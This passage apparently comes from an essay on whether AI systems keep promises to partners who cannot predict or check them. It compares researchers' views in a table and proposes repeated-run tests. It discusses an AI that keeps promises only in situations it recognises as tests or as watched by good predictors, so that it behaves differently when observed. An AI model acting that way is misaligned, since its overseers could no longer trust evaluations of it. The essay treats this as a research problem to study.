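| Yudkowsky and Soares | Keeps them | Breaks them | Breaks them |
| Benson-Tilsen | Keeps them | More likely to keep them | Breaks them |
| Kaarel | Keeps them | A few AIs keep them | A few AIs keep them |

A commenter under *Honorable AI* pointed out that researchers can run the same AI over and over, but can't put Derek Parfit in Parfit's hitchhiker even once, let alone 10,000 times without his remembering. Researchers could use these repeated runs to check whether AIs that say they would keep their word in strange situations actually do.

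Promise-keeping is hard to test because an AI that suspects a test has reason to think that someone is predicting it. An AI that kept promises only to good predictors might therefore keep them in every test it recognised. Researchers would have to convince it that its partner couldn't predict it and that nobody would ever find out, which gets harder as AIs become more capable. They could also check whether increasingly capable AIs continue to keep promises to weaker partners. A steady decline in promise-keeping would support Yudkowsky and Soares. Consistent promise-keeping would favour Kaarel, but it wouldn't rule out a failure at some higher level of ability.
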